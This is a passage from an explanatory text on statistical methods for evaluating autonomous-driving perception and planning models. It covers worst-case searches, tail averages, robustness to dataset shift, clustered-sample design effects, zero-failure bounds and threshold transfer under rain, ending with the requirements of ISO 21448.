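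A surrogate model is a cheap statistical model that predicts the loss in settings the developer hasn't tested. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The search can then choose the setting with the highest value of

predicted loss + k × uncertainty.

Suppose the surrogate model predicts a loss of 12 points with an uncertainty of 1 in one setting, and 9 points with an uncertainty of 4 in another. Adding k = 2 times the uncertainty gives 14 and 17, so the search tests the second setting, where the loss could be much larger than predicted. The developer adds the result to the model and repeats the process. At the end, the developer still has to run the detector in the setting that looks worst, because the model can be badly wrong about a sudden failure.

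If the measurements are precise, the largest loss found is a lower limit on the true worst case. No finite search can prove that a worse setting doesn't exist, but random testing can put an upper limit on how common such settings could be. If 1% of settings had a loss above 20 points, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. A developer who tests 300 and finds none can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of settings are that bad. The 1% applies to the distribution the developer sampled from, which may differ from the traffic on the road.

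### Excluding impossible settings

An unrestricted search tends to find unrealistic settings. A simulator may let the developer combine a midday sun with a night sky, or heavy rain with dry asphalt, and a detector that was not trained on such images may well fail on them. The worst-case sensitivity would then be large because of conditions no vehicle will encounter. A failure in snow is also irrelevant to a claim about an ODD that excludes snow, provided the vehicle reliably stays out of snow.

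Schubert and colleagues limited their analysis of a vehicle model to speeds up to 130 km/h, road friction between 0.25 and 1.1, accelerations up to 6 m/s² and a flat road. A search that drew each value independently from these ranges could still combine the lowest friction with the highest acceleration, although tyres on that surface can deliver only about 0.25 × 9.81 ≈ 2.5 m/s². The developer therefore also needs rules that connect the factors, such as a limit on acceleration that depends on friction, or a requirement that the road be wet whenever it rains.

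Restricting the search to combinations that appear in the recordings would exclude impossible settings, but also possible ones that the test drives missed, such as fog at night. If the permitted set is too small, the worst case will look better than it is.

### A strict maximum or a tail average?

An average can hide a severe failure, which is why *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* uses the maximum. Declaring an ODD also means promising that the system works in every setting inside it. The detector's good performance elsewhere doesn't protect a pedestrian on a dark rural road, and some vehicles may drive that road every night.

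The maximum is a flawed measure because it depends on how finely the developer divides the data. Suppose the far pedestrians form two equally large groups, and in the dark the detector loses 7 points on those at 30 to 60 m and 13 points on those beyond 60 m. Splitting the groups raises the worst-case sensitivity from 10 to 13 points, although the detector is the same. If the developer keeps splitting until each setting contains one pedestrian, the maximum will be 100 points if the detector finds even one person by day and misses the same person at night.

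The tail average avoids this by fixing the size of the worst group. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, search over all subpopulations that make up at least a chosen share of the data and take the one with the highest average error. They show that this equals the average over the worst share, which finance calls conditional value at risk. The same formula works for the loss from darkness. If D is the loss in a randomly chosen pedestrian's setting, the tail average is

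T(s) = min over c of [c + E(max(D − c, 0)) / s].

The best value of c is the smallest loss within the worst share. In the day mix, the 20% of pedestrians who are far away lose 10 points and the 80% who are near lose 5. The worst half includes all the far pedestrians and some near ones, so c is 5 and T is 5 + (0.2 × 5)/0.5 = 7 points. T equals the strict maximum, 10, for the worst fifth and the adjusted gap, 6, for all pedestrians. Dividing the far pedestrians into two groups doesn't change any of these three values of T.

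Li and colleagues suggest setting s to the share of the smallest group that needs protection. In a dataset for predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they chose 5%, the share of the least represented racial group among patients aged 50 or older. Alternatively, the developer can set the largest acceptable average loss and find the smallest s that meets it. In the example, T is 5 + 1/s points for any s of at least 0.2, so a limit of 8 points gives s = 1/3. Every group containing at least a third of the pedestrians then loses no more than 8 points on average. Li and colleagues call this smallest s a certificate of robustness, and a lower value is better.

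A tail average can still obscure a severe drop in performance that affects few pedestrians. If darkness lowers performance by 60 points for 0.5% of pedestrians and by 10 points for another 19.5%, the average drop over the worst fifth is only 11.25 points. A developer who has named a few dangerous settings in advance, and has plenty of data on each, should report the maximum drop over them. With thousands of automatically generated settings, the tail average is more stable, and the developer can report it for several values of s.

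The developer observes whether the detector found each pedestrian, but not the underlying recall under those conditions. Taking the worst fifth of the individual results would only select missed pedestrians, with a recall of zero. To estimate the tail, Li and colleagues instead fit a model that predicts the error from attributes such as distance and light. They use it to select the worst group in data that the model has not seen, then correct its predictions with the actual results. When the cut-off for selecting this group is accurate, the estimate is close to the group's actual average error.

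The factors that matter most in the tail may differ from those that matter most on average. *New sensitivity analysis subordinated to a contrast* (Fort, Klein and Rachdi, 2018) gives an example with Y = X₁ + X₂, where X₁ is occasionally very large and X₂ is occasionally very negative. Both have a first-order Sobol index of 0.5. With the variance replaced by a measure suited to the 95% quantile, the paper's formulas give indices of about 0.70 for X₁ and 0.09 for X₂. If Y were a detector's distance error, the two factors would rank equally by variance, although X₁ causes nearly all the very large overestimates.

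### Changing how often it is dark at each distance

A winter timetable may put more of a fleet's driving after sunset without changing how far away pedestrians are. To find out how much overall recall could fall, an analyst can reweight the existing recordings, but must keep the mix of distances fixed. Otherwise, the search for the worst case will mostly select distant pedestrians.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, developed a method for this. The analyst divides the variables into those that must keep their distribution (Z, here distance), those whose distribution may change for a given Z (W, here light), and those that follow from both. The worst-case risk is

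R(s) = max over h of E[h(W, Z) μ(W, Z)] / s, with E[h(W, Z) | Z] = s.

Here μ is the expected miss rate and h is the fraction of pedestrians with a given light and distance whom the analyst selects. The condition on the right means that the analyst selects the same share s at every distance. (Subbaswamy and colleagues write this share as 1 − α, while Li and colleagues write it as α.)

For the 2,000 pedestrians in the running example, the worst half depends heavily on that condition:

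| | All | Worst half, any mix | Worst half, distances fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, day | 800 | 0 | 250 |
| Near, night | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Far, day | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Far, night | 700 | 700 | 450 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

Without the condition, 90% of the selected pedestrians are far away, compared with 45% in the full data, and recall falls by 19 points. With the condition, recall falls by about 2 points. If the analyst selects 27% of the pedestrians or fewer, all of them were seen at night and recall is 0.72, the same as under do(night). Subbaswamy and colleagues treat such a shift as a real intervention only if Z accounts for the confounding, as it does here.

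One evaluation of the method used a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It kept demographics and disease status fixed and varied how often doctors ordered a laboratory test. At the hospital that supplied the data, doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients. The worst 39% of the sample had an ordering rate of 23%, the same as at a second hospital with similar patients. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was roughly equal to the estimated worst case and well within the estimate's 95% interval.

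This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, between two hospitals in the same network. Accuracy is also a crude measure for this task because only 2.1% of the patients in the full dataset had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be about 98% accurate.

Like the other methods for recorded data, this one needs overlap. Subbaswamy and colleagues note, for example, that emergency department data can't reliably show how a model will perform in an intensive care unit. The confidence intervals also require independent samples and sufficiently accurate estimates of μ and of the cut-off for the worst group. Frames from one drive are not independent. A heavily smoothed model of μ can miss a small region of high error and make the worst case look milder than it is.

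Li and colleagues dispute the proof behind the estimator, arguing that it treats the cut-off as a separate unknown without properly correcting for errors in it. The practical effect may be small because the formula for the tail average is flat near the best cut-off, so a small error in the cut-off hardly changes the result. An analyst can check this by estimating the cut-off on different parts of the data.

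### Limiting the size of the shift

Fixing the subpopulation's share of the data can still allow an implausible shift. In an example from *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022), doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. For any share below 27%, the worst subpopulation consists of healthy patients who were all tested and sick patients who were not, though no hospital would test patients this way.

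They instead limit how far each probability may move. For light and distance, the analyst adds a number δ to the log odds that a pedestrian at a given distance appears at night:

new log odds of night at distance z = old log odds + δ(z), with √(Σ δ(z)²) ≤ λ.

The analyst then looks for the δ that causes the most misses, while holding fixed the distances and the recall for each combination of light and distance. An analyst who knows more about the plans can restrict δ further, for example by requiring the same shift at every distance.

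Reweighting the data for every possible δ is slow, and a few pedestrians may receive enormous weights. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the expected error with a quadratic function:

error(δ) ≈ error(0) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The gradient g comes from the covariance between the error and the shifting variable among similar cases, and H describes the curvature. Both can come from the original data, and standard algorithms can find the maximum of a quadratic function within the limit λ efficiently. With the same δ at both distances, the running example gives g = 0.0132 and H = −0.0018:

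| δ | Odds of night multiplied by | Exact recall | Approximate recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.738 | 0.738 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.729 | 0.727 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.722 | 0.712 |

The approximation is very accurate for the small shift but fails for the large one. It gives a recall of 0.712, which is impossible because recall would be 0.72 even if every pedestrian appeared at night.

Thams and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that labels generated faces as male or female. They let 31 probabilities shift, such as how often older women are bald, with λ = 2. On average over 100 simulated datasets, the worst shifts found by the quadratic method lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%, while those found by direct reweighting lowered it only to 88.9%. Reweighting had given an estimated accuracy of 82.1% for its own shifts. The optimiser had apparently picked shifts for which the estimate was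 too low by chance, so it exaggerated the loss and missed worse shifts.

The method assumes that the analyst has recorded the variables that shift and can describe their distributions with a broad class of formulas. This class covers any distribution over categories such as day and night. The method also assumes that images with the same attributes stay the same, which would not hold with a new headlamp or a denser kind of fog. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) relaxes this second assumption with a measure that allows the mix of cases to change and the data themselves to be corrupted.

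Other later measures reverse the search by finding the smallest shift that makes performance unacceptable. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes these measures as easier to interpret because nobody has to choose λ. In the running example, the odds of night would have to rise about 6.4-fold at both distances for recall to fall to a limit of 0.73. No change in the frequency of night alone would lower recall to 0.70.

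The worst shift also depends on the score used to measure performance. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (2024) found that a worst case for accuracy can understate the worst case for decisions based on a model's predictions. The traffic mix with the lowest recall may likewise differ from the one with the most late braking, so the analyst should repeat the search for each outcome that matters.

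None of these methods can make up for a condition missing from the data, such as clear nights in the SensorRainFall recordings. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) handles such cases by taking the worst value among all models that fit the data. Its calculations cover only linear models, but a developer could apply the same principle to SensorRainFall and assume a large loss on clear nights until someone records one.

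### The worst of twenty cells looks worse than it is

Suppose a developer divides the test data into 20 cells with 50 pedestrians each, and the true recall is 0.80 in every cell. By chance, the observed recall in a cell varies with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 points. The lowest of 20 such values lies about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean on average, so the developer should expect the worst cell to have an observed recall near 0.69, even though the detector has no weak cell. There is a 71% chance that at least one cell has an observed recall of 0.70 or less.

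Noise inflates worst-case sensitivity even more, since each loss is a difference between two noisy recalls. If each cell had 50 pedestrians by day and 50 at night, and true recall were 0.80 throughout, the largest apparent loss from darkness would be about 15 points, even though the true loss is zero. Small cells are the most likely to look extreme. A long adaptive search on noisy data makes the problem worse because it compares many more settings.

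Marketing researchers call this effect the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies companies that test several versions of something, pick the one with the best result and then overestimate it. It shows that the difference between the error about the chosen version and the error about the truly best one equals the regret, which is what the company loses by choosing the wrong version. A developer's equivalent of regret is spending money on a cell that only looked worst while a weaker one goes unrepaired.

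The most reliable remedy is to retest the worst cell on fresh data. In the example, its recall would return to 0.80 on average. If new recordings are too expensive, the developer can divide the existing data in half, choose the worst cell in one half and measure it in the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. All frames from one sequence must stay in the same half. Selection is noisier with this method, because the developer chooses using only 25 pedestrians per cell.

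Simultaneous intervals account for the number of comparisons without new data. Among 20 independent 95% intervals, there is a 64% chance that at least one misses the true value. To reduce this to 5%, the developer can use a 99.75% interval for each cell. For a cell where the detector found 34 of 50 pedestrians, this widens the interval for the detection rate from 0.55–0.81 to 0.48–0.88. The lower end is still a valid lower bound even though the developer picked the cell for its low score, but with so few pedestrians it may be too low to support a useful claim.

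Partial pooling moves each cell's recall towards the overall mean. The cell keeps a fraction

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

of its distance from the mean, where τ is the standard deviation of the true recalls and σ the chance error. If τ is 5 points and σ is 5.7, w is 0.44, and an observed recall of 0.68 becomes 0.75. If the cells differ no more than chance would predict, τ is zero and all of them move to 0.80. This usually improves the estimates as a group, but it can be dangerous for a cell that really is exceptional. With the same w, a true recall of 0.50 would turn into an estimate of about 0.67. A developer can use pooled values to decide which cells to retest, but should not clear a dangerous condition on the strength of one.

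A correction isn't always worthwhile. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that splitting the data in this way reduced bias best when the options were similar, but the uncorrected estimate did best when the differences were large. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026), which deals with patient subgroups in clinical trials, presents a correction that removes most of the bias but leaves a remainder about as large as the standard error, whereas an estimate from fresh data doesn't have this bias.

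### How much image noise does a driving model tolerate?

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, looked for the worst case among driving manoeuvres. They tested Alpamayo R1, a model that turns camera images into a planned path and a written explanation, on 1,996 recorded clips. They added random noise to each clip at four strengths (standard deviations of 10, 30, 50 and 70). They called a strength safe if the average error of the planned path stayed within 15% of its value without noise. Over all clips, the highest safe strength was 50.

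| Manoeuvre | Clips | Path error without noise | Highest safe noise | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging right around an obstacle | 7 | 1.94 m | 30 | 30–70 |
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 m | 50 | 10–70 |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 50 | 30–70 |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 70 | 30–70 |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 m | 70 | 50–70 |
| Stop signal | 302 | 2.47 m | 70 | 50–70 |
| Intersection | 344 | 2.12 m | 70 | 50–70 |

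Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single limit of 50 is too strict for four of the six manoeuvres with at least 30 clips. The evidence is weak, because every interval in the table includes both 50 and 70. When they resampled the clips, intersections reached 70 in only 58% of resamples and stop signals in 56%, which they describe as suggestive. Right turns reached 70 in 97.5% of resamples, but their error fell as the noise increased, which Priyadershi and Frtunikj attribute to the small sample.

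The overall limit was also nearly 70 instead of 50. At a strength of 70, the average error for the clips in these seven categories was 2.214 m, half a centimetre above the permitted maximum of 2.209 m. Because 70 was the strongest noise tested, the true limit may be higher for the manoeuvres that passed at that strength.

The worst manoeuvre, nudging around an obstacle, has only 7 clips. It may really be the most fragile, since it requires precise steering, but with so few clips it could easily come last by chance. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat it as a pilot result and ask for at least 30 clips. The choice of scale also affects which manoeuvres pass. A 15% limit permits an extra 0.20 m of error in lane keeping and 0.47 m in a right turn, so some manoeuvres pass partly because their error was already large.

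They also found that tolerating more noise didn't mean failing less severely. They grouped the runs in which noise, fog or a brightness change altered the model's explanation into severity bands, based on how far the planned path moved. The two most severe bands contained 11.8% of these runs at stop signals, 8.8% at intersections and 2.9% in lane keeping. These were about 3% of all disturbed runs at stop signals and intersections, and under 1% in lane keeping. A threshold for the first noticeable loss would not reveal this difference.

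These results concern planning in only one model. The planned path may stay the same when the model misses a pedestrian on the pavement, and it may change even when the model recognised everything in the image. To find the worst case for a perception system, a developer would have to measure recall at each noise level.

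## How many independent recordings does a claim about one condition need?

The worst manoeuvre in the noise test had only 7 clips, and counting frames instead of recordings can hide such a shortage. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Milin Patel and Rolf Jung count 968 frames of daytime rain in the nuScenes validation set, but these frames come from only 24 scenes. For a claim about rain, the number of scenes matters more than the number of frames.

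### Frames from one drive repeat each other

The nuScenes annotators labelled two frames per second, so a 20-second scene has about 40 labelled frames. A pedestrian who stands still appears in many of them, and if the detector misses her in one frame, it will probably miss her in the next.

How long an error lasts depends on its cause. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) considers a detector that misjudges the position of an oncoming car. The errors in successive frames can be independent if rain interferes with the signal, but the error returns in every frame if the car's paint reflects badly. Persistent errors are also more dangerous. With independent misses at a rate of 10% per frame, a detector would miss the same pedestrian five frames in a row in 1 case out of 100,000. If every miss persisted, this would happen in 1 case out of 10.

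### The design effect

Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two frames from the same sequence. It is 0 if such frames are no more alike than frames from different sequences, and 1 if all frames in a sequence give the same result. If each result has variance v, the sum of m results from one sequence has variance

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the design effect, D. With n frames in total, the effective sample size is n/D, the number of independent frames that would give an equally precise average.

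The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames in 150 scenes, so m is about 40.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective number of frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6,019 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 1,225 |
| 0.5 | 20.6 | 293 |
| 1 | 40.1 | 150 |

If ρ is 0.5, the whole set contains about as much information as 290 independent frames. Annotating twice as many frames from the same scenes would raise that number only to 296, while adding 150 new scenes would double it.

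The 15 night scenes contain 602 frames, which are equivalent to about 29 independent frames. Suppose the detector passes some test on 60% of the 602 frames. The 95% margin of error would be about 4 points either way if they were all independent, but with the equivalent of 29 it is about 18. A loss of 5 or 10 points, like those in the running example, would fall within that margin.

The 0.5 is an assumption, and Patel and Jung leave estimating this dependence to future work. It can vary widely in tests of language models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for dependence among questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark with about 45 questions for each industrial maintenance rule, ρ was about 0.9, and the effective sample size was only around 130.

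The same data can also have several effective sample sizes, depending on the cutoff being studied. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, found that 1,000 rows from one collection of documents were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for a cutoff at the median and 621 for one at the 95th percentile. The effective sample size depends on whether cases in a group tend to fall on the same side of the cutoff, and the correlation of their raw scores can be a poor measure of that. For a claim about missed pedestrians, the analyst should therefore calculate ρ from the hits and misses, not from the detector's confidence.

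Recall is calculated over pedestrians rather than frames, and busy streets have many more pedestrians than quiet ones. For unequal groups, Noonan replaces m with Σm²/Σm, which gives large groups more weight. Suppose nine scenes contain 10 pedestrians each and the tenth contains 110. The ordinary mean is 20 per scene, but the weighted mean is 65. If ρ is 0.1, the 200 pedestrians provide as much information as 27 independent ones, whereas using the ordinary mean would give 69.

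### Resampling by sequence

An analyst can also calculate a margin of error without estimating ρ, by using a cluster bootstrap. If there are 150 scenes, the analyst draws 150 at random with replacement, keeping all frames of a drawn scene together, and recalculates the score. After a thousand or more repetitions, the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores gives the margin of error. This method also works for AP, which has no simple formula for its error.

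*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows that even many samples can leave it unclear which method is better if they come from few scenes. It compares monitors, programs that predict whether a vehicle's planned path will end in a collision. One test used 28,025 samples from 14 scenes and scored each monitor by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collision case receives a higher risk value than a randomly chosen safe one. The best monitor scored 7.4 points higher than a simple rule, but when the researchers resampled whole scenes, the 95% interval for that difference ran from −0.9 to 14.4.

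Training also adds variation, because a network's results depend on its random starting point. *EviScope* reports an mAP gain for its detector, with an interval of 0.23 to 1.72 points from resampling the 75 scenes alone. Resampling the three training runs as well widened the interval to −0.08 to 2.38 points, which includes zero.

With few sequences, even a cluster bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated texts grouped by person, much as frames are grouped by sequence. With about 30 texts per person and fewer than 20 people, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Two methods worked better: resampling people and then each person's texts, and using the effective sample size in a standard formula with a further correction for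 the small number of people. For ten rain scenes, that correction would reduce the effective sample size by another quarter.

Resampling can't measure uncertainty about the failure rate when the data contain no failures, because every resample also contains none. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports this problem for a model that passed all 40 test scenarios. The bootstrap interval for the model's failure rate had zero width, although an exact calculation gave an upper limit of 8.8%.

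### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a developer wants to show that a detector fails in fewer than a share α of rain sequences, where a failure might be missing a pedestrian within braking distance. As in the random test of 300 settings, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent sequences would be (1 − α)ⁿ if the true failure rate were exactly α. This chance must be no larger than a small error probability δ:

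(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

| Limit α | Failure-free units, δ = 0.05 | Failure-free units, δ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 72 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |

For δ = 0.05, n is roughly 3/α. Making the limit α ten times smaller requires about ten times as many recordings, while halving δ increases the number by less than a quarter.

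These numbers are minimums. A single failure raises the requirement for a 1% limit from 299 sequences to 473. A developer who plans for exactly 299 also needs a detector with a failure rate far below the limit, because one with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing all 299 without a failure.

Refuting such a claim takes much less data. If a detector failed in 2 of 10 independent rain sequences, a true failure rate of 1% or less would be very unlikely, because a 1% rate gives only a 0.4% chance of two or more failures.

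The bound holds only if the units are independent. Suppose 299 frames come from 8 scenes, and the detector fails on every frame in 1% of all scenes and never in the others. The chance of seeing no failure is then 0.99⁸, or 92%, whereas the formula gives 5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that clustering always makes a failure-free result more likely by chance, and that putting the effective sample size into the formula is only a rough correction.

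Engineers have long tested mechanical and electrical parts this way. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that engineers often assume the same failure probability in every run. Road recordings vary much more than identical parts. If the developer draws the sequences at random from the conditions in the claim, the bound applies to the average failure rate over those conditions. However, 299 sequences of drizzle don't support a claim about heavy rain.

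For very rare events, the amount of data needed becomes impractical. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies the same bound to fatal accidents and estimates that human drivers cause at most one fatal accident per 250 million km. To show with 95% confidence that an automated vehicle does no worse than that rate, a developer would need about 750 million km without a fatality.

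### A threshold chosen in clear weather and used in rain

Patel and Jung tested these ideas on two driving datasets, nuScenes and the smaller KITTI. They wanted to know whether a LiDAR detector that meets a performance target under one condition also meets it under another. Their car detector combines four PointPillars networks, trained from different random starting points, and keeps a detection if at least three of the four find the car.

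They then calculated two measures of uncertainty for each detection. The spatial measure rises as the networks' boxes overlap less, and the existence measure rises as the networks become less confident. Detections whose uncertainty is above a threshold never reach the software that plans the vehicle's path. A stricter threshold removes more wrong detections but also more real cars. The performance target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, calculated for each frame and then averaged over frames. The researchers set limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, along with exploratory limits of 5% and 10%.

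To choose a threshold, they started with the strictest candidate and relaxed it step by step. Each candidate had to pass a statistical test with an error probability of 5%, and they kept the last one before the first failure. This gives a guarantee only for data like those used for the choice. They therefore applied the threshold unchanged under another condition and calculated a 95% interval for the share of wrong detections there. The interval leads to one of three outcomes:

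| Interval under the new condition | Outcome | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely within the limit | Applicable | Use the threshold, if enough real cars still reach the planner |
| Entirely above the limit | Not applicable | Choose a new threshold for this condition, restrict the ODD or add a safeguard elsewhere |
| On both sides of the limit | Not determined | Treat the condition as unverified and record more |

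If even the strictest candidate threshold fails under the original condition, there is no threshold to transfer. Patel and Jung record this case as a separate result.

The tests moved thresholds between near and far distance on each dataset, between clear weather and rain on nuScenes, and between the two datasets, each with its own trained detector. These four pairs of conditions, tested in both directions with both measures, five random divisions of the data and limits of 1%, 5% and 10%, make 240 tests. No threshold passed at the two stricter limits, 1% and 5%.

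### 168 verdicts or 5

Patel and Jung reached a verdict of "applicable" or "not applicable" in 168 of the 240 tests when they counted each frame as an independent unit, but in only 5 when they counted each recorded sequence as one unit. All 5 verdicts were "applicable" and came from tests on nuScenes at the exploratory limit of 10%.

The zero-failure bound explains most of this collapse. At a limit of 1%, choosing a threshold takes at least 299 units and testing it takes at least another 368, but the nuScenes validation set has only 150 scenes. Patel and Jung divided these into 15 scenes for setting up the candidates, 68 for choosing a threshold and 67 for testing it. Each of the two larger parts had only 9 to 12 rain scenes, too few even for a limit of 10%. Testing on 12 rain scenes without a failure could have confirmed a limit no lower than 26%. KITTI had only 20 to 22 drives for choosing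 a threshold.

Counting sequences is somewhat pessimistic because it reduces 40 frames to one value. The test Patel and Jung used also ignores how much these values vary, so a more powerful test might have produced a few more verdicts. But counting sequences could also be too optimistic. Several nuScenes scenes come from the same continuous drive, with the same vehicle, day and weather, so there may be fewer independent units than scenes. Patel and Jung treat the sequence as the unit unless someone shows that frames are independent, which is the safer rule. They added the sequence count after seeing the frame results, but this is less worrying than usual because the change weakened their findings.

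They also checked whether the frame results arose because neighbouring frames were in both the selection and test data. When they kept each sequence whole but still counted frames, the "not applicable" outcomes that had appeared in at least four of the five divisions did so again. This makes the failures more believable, but the five divisions reuse the same recordings, so they are not five separate confirmations.

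A threshold can be judged "applicable" even if it rejects most correct detections. In the frame count, thresholds that still met the 1% limit after a transfer let through at most 29% of the correct detections. A threshold that rejects everything would meet any limit, because it lets no wrong detections through. Patel and Jung therefore ask for a second target on the share of real cars that reach the planner.

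### What the rain result leaves unproved

For the existence measure, Patel and Jung chose a threshold in clear weather at the 10% limit and used it in rain. In one division of the data, the mean share of wrong detections per frame rose from 0.09 to 0.17. AUROC, here the chance that a wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a correct one, rose from 0.844 to 0.856, so a developer who monitored only AUROC would have missed the problem.

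AUROC missed the change because it doesn't depend on how many detections are wrong. Before any threshold, 33% of detections were wrong in clear weather and 42% in rain. In clear weather, 12% of all accepted detections were wrong, which means that the threshold accepted a wrong detection about 28% as often as a correct one. With the same ratio in rain, the share of wrong detections would be

0.42 × 0.28 / (0.42 × 0.28 + 0.58) = 0.17,

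which matches the measured value. The threshold separated right from wrong about as well as before, but it had more wrong detections to deal with.

The average over frames rose further, starting at 0.09 instead of 0.12, because the wrong detections were also spread differently across frames. Suppose one frame has nine accepted detections, another has one, and one of the ten is wrong. If the wrong detection is in the frame with nine, the average share of wrong detections per frame is about 6%. If it is the only detection in its frame, the average is 50%.

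These results do not prove that the target fails in rain. The "not applicable" verdicts for rain appeared only at the exploratory limits and only when frames were counted as independent. With so few rain scenes, the increase in the share of wrong detections could be due to chance. If that share varied between rain scenes with a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval from 11 scenes would run from about 0.07 to 0.27, which includes the clear-weather value. The AUROC figures have no intervals, so their small rise is not evidence that the uncertainty measure works better in rain.

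It also doesn't prove that rain was the cause. Patel and Jung left out night scenes to keep the lighting similar, but the rain scenes still differed from the clear ones in location and traffic. The rain label doesn't separate falling rain from a wet road, and some "clear" scenes may have wet roads from earlier showers. More recordings of the same kind would narrow the interval but not remove these differences, so the developer would still have to adjust for location and traffic or record both kinds of weather on the same routes.

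The results may also not carry over to other detectors. Patel and Jung tested one detector design and one class of object. Under the three-out-of-four rule, the nuScenes detector found only about 40% of all annotated cars, and its networks had received only about half the usual training. They also count a detection as wrong if its box overlaps the annotated car too little, which may be stricter on distant cars than the usual nuScenes rule.

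### Planning the recordings

Patel and Jung point out that a developer can calculate the minimum number of sequences before recording anything. For a 1% limit in rain, choosing and testing a threshold would take at least 299 + 368 = 667 sequences. At 20 seconds each, that is less than four hours of footage, but one four-hour drive in the rain would not be enough because the sequences need to come from different days, streets and showers.

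If rain made up 16% of the recordings, as daytime rain scenes do in the nuScenes validation set, the developer would need about 4,200 scenes to obtain 667 rainy ones. It is cheaper to send cars out when it rains. Oversampling rain this way gives it more weight in an overall average than it has on the road but does not affect a claim about rain alone.

A safety argument that relies on several conditions at once has to divide δ among them. For ten conditions, the minimum for testing a 1% limit rises from 368 to 597 sequences per condition, and each condition needs its own set, for a total of 5,970.

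The zero-failure bound suits claims about rare failures. The loss of recall from darkness is a difference between two averages, so it needs a separate calculation. In the running example, recall for near pedestrians falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The developer would need about 430 independent pedestrians by day and as many at night to have an 80% chance of detecting this loss at the usual 5% significance level. If each sequence contains 20 pedestrians and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and the requirement rises to about 1,250 pedestrians, or 63 sequences, in each kind of light.

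Recording the same places under both conditions can reduce this number. Miller gives the standard error of a difference between two scores on the same test items as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation).

Miller compares two language models on the same questions, but the formula also works for one detector on the same streets by day and at night. If the two standard errors are equal and the scores have a correlation of 0.5 across streets, pairing halves the variance of the difference, so about 32 pairs of sequences would give the same precision as 63 unpaired sequences in each kind of light.

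## What should a safety evaluation report about a factor?

The people who decide whether a vehicle may drive at night usually have not run the tests, so they rely on a written evaluation. A single recall value for "night" gives them too little information to decide. The standards for automated driving require developers to examine the conditions in which a system fails, but leave most of the statistics to them.

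### What the standards require

The main document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448. It deals with systems that behave dangerously without having a fault such as a broken sensor or a software bug, which an older series of standards, ISO 26262, covers. Such a system might perceive its surroundings wrongly or be unable to cope with diverse environmental conditions. The standard's central term is the triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario that sets off hazardous behaviour. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2024), an entry in a taxonomy of automated driving, gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes.

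The developer first sets an acceptance criterion, which defines how much risk from the vehicle is reasonable. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the standard, gives the example of one accident per given number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. The developer must then evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions.

Deriving a required recall from a limit on accidents per kilometre is hard. Werling and colleagues note that, for systems that don't rely on an attentive driver, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle's risk limit down into requirements for its components but is vague about how. Extending a statistical argument from one condition to another is also hard. Patel and Jung point out in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that the standard's example of such an argument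 assumes a single environment and does not state what holds in a different one.

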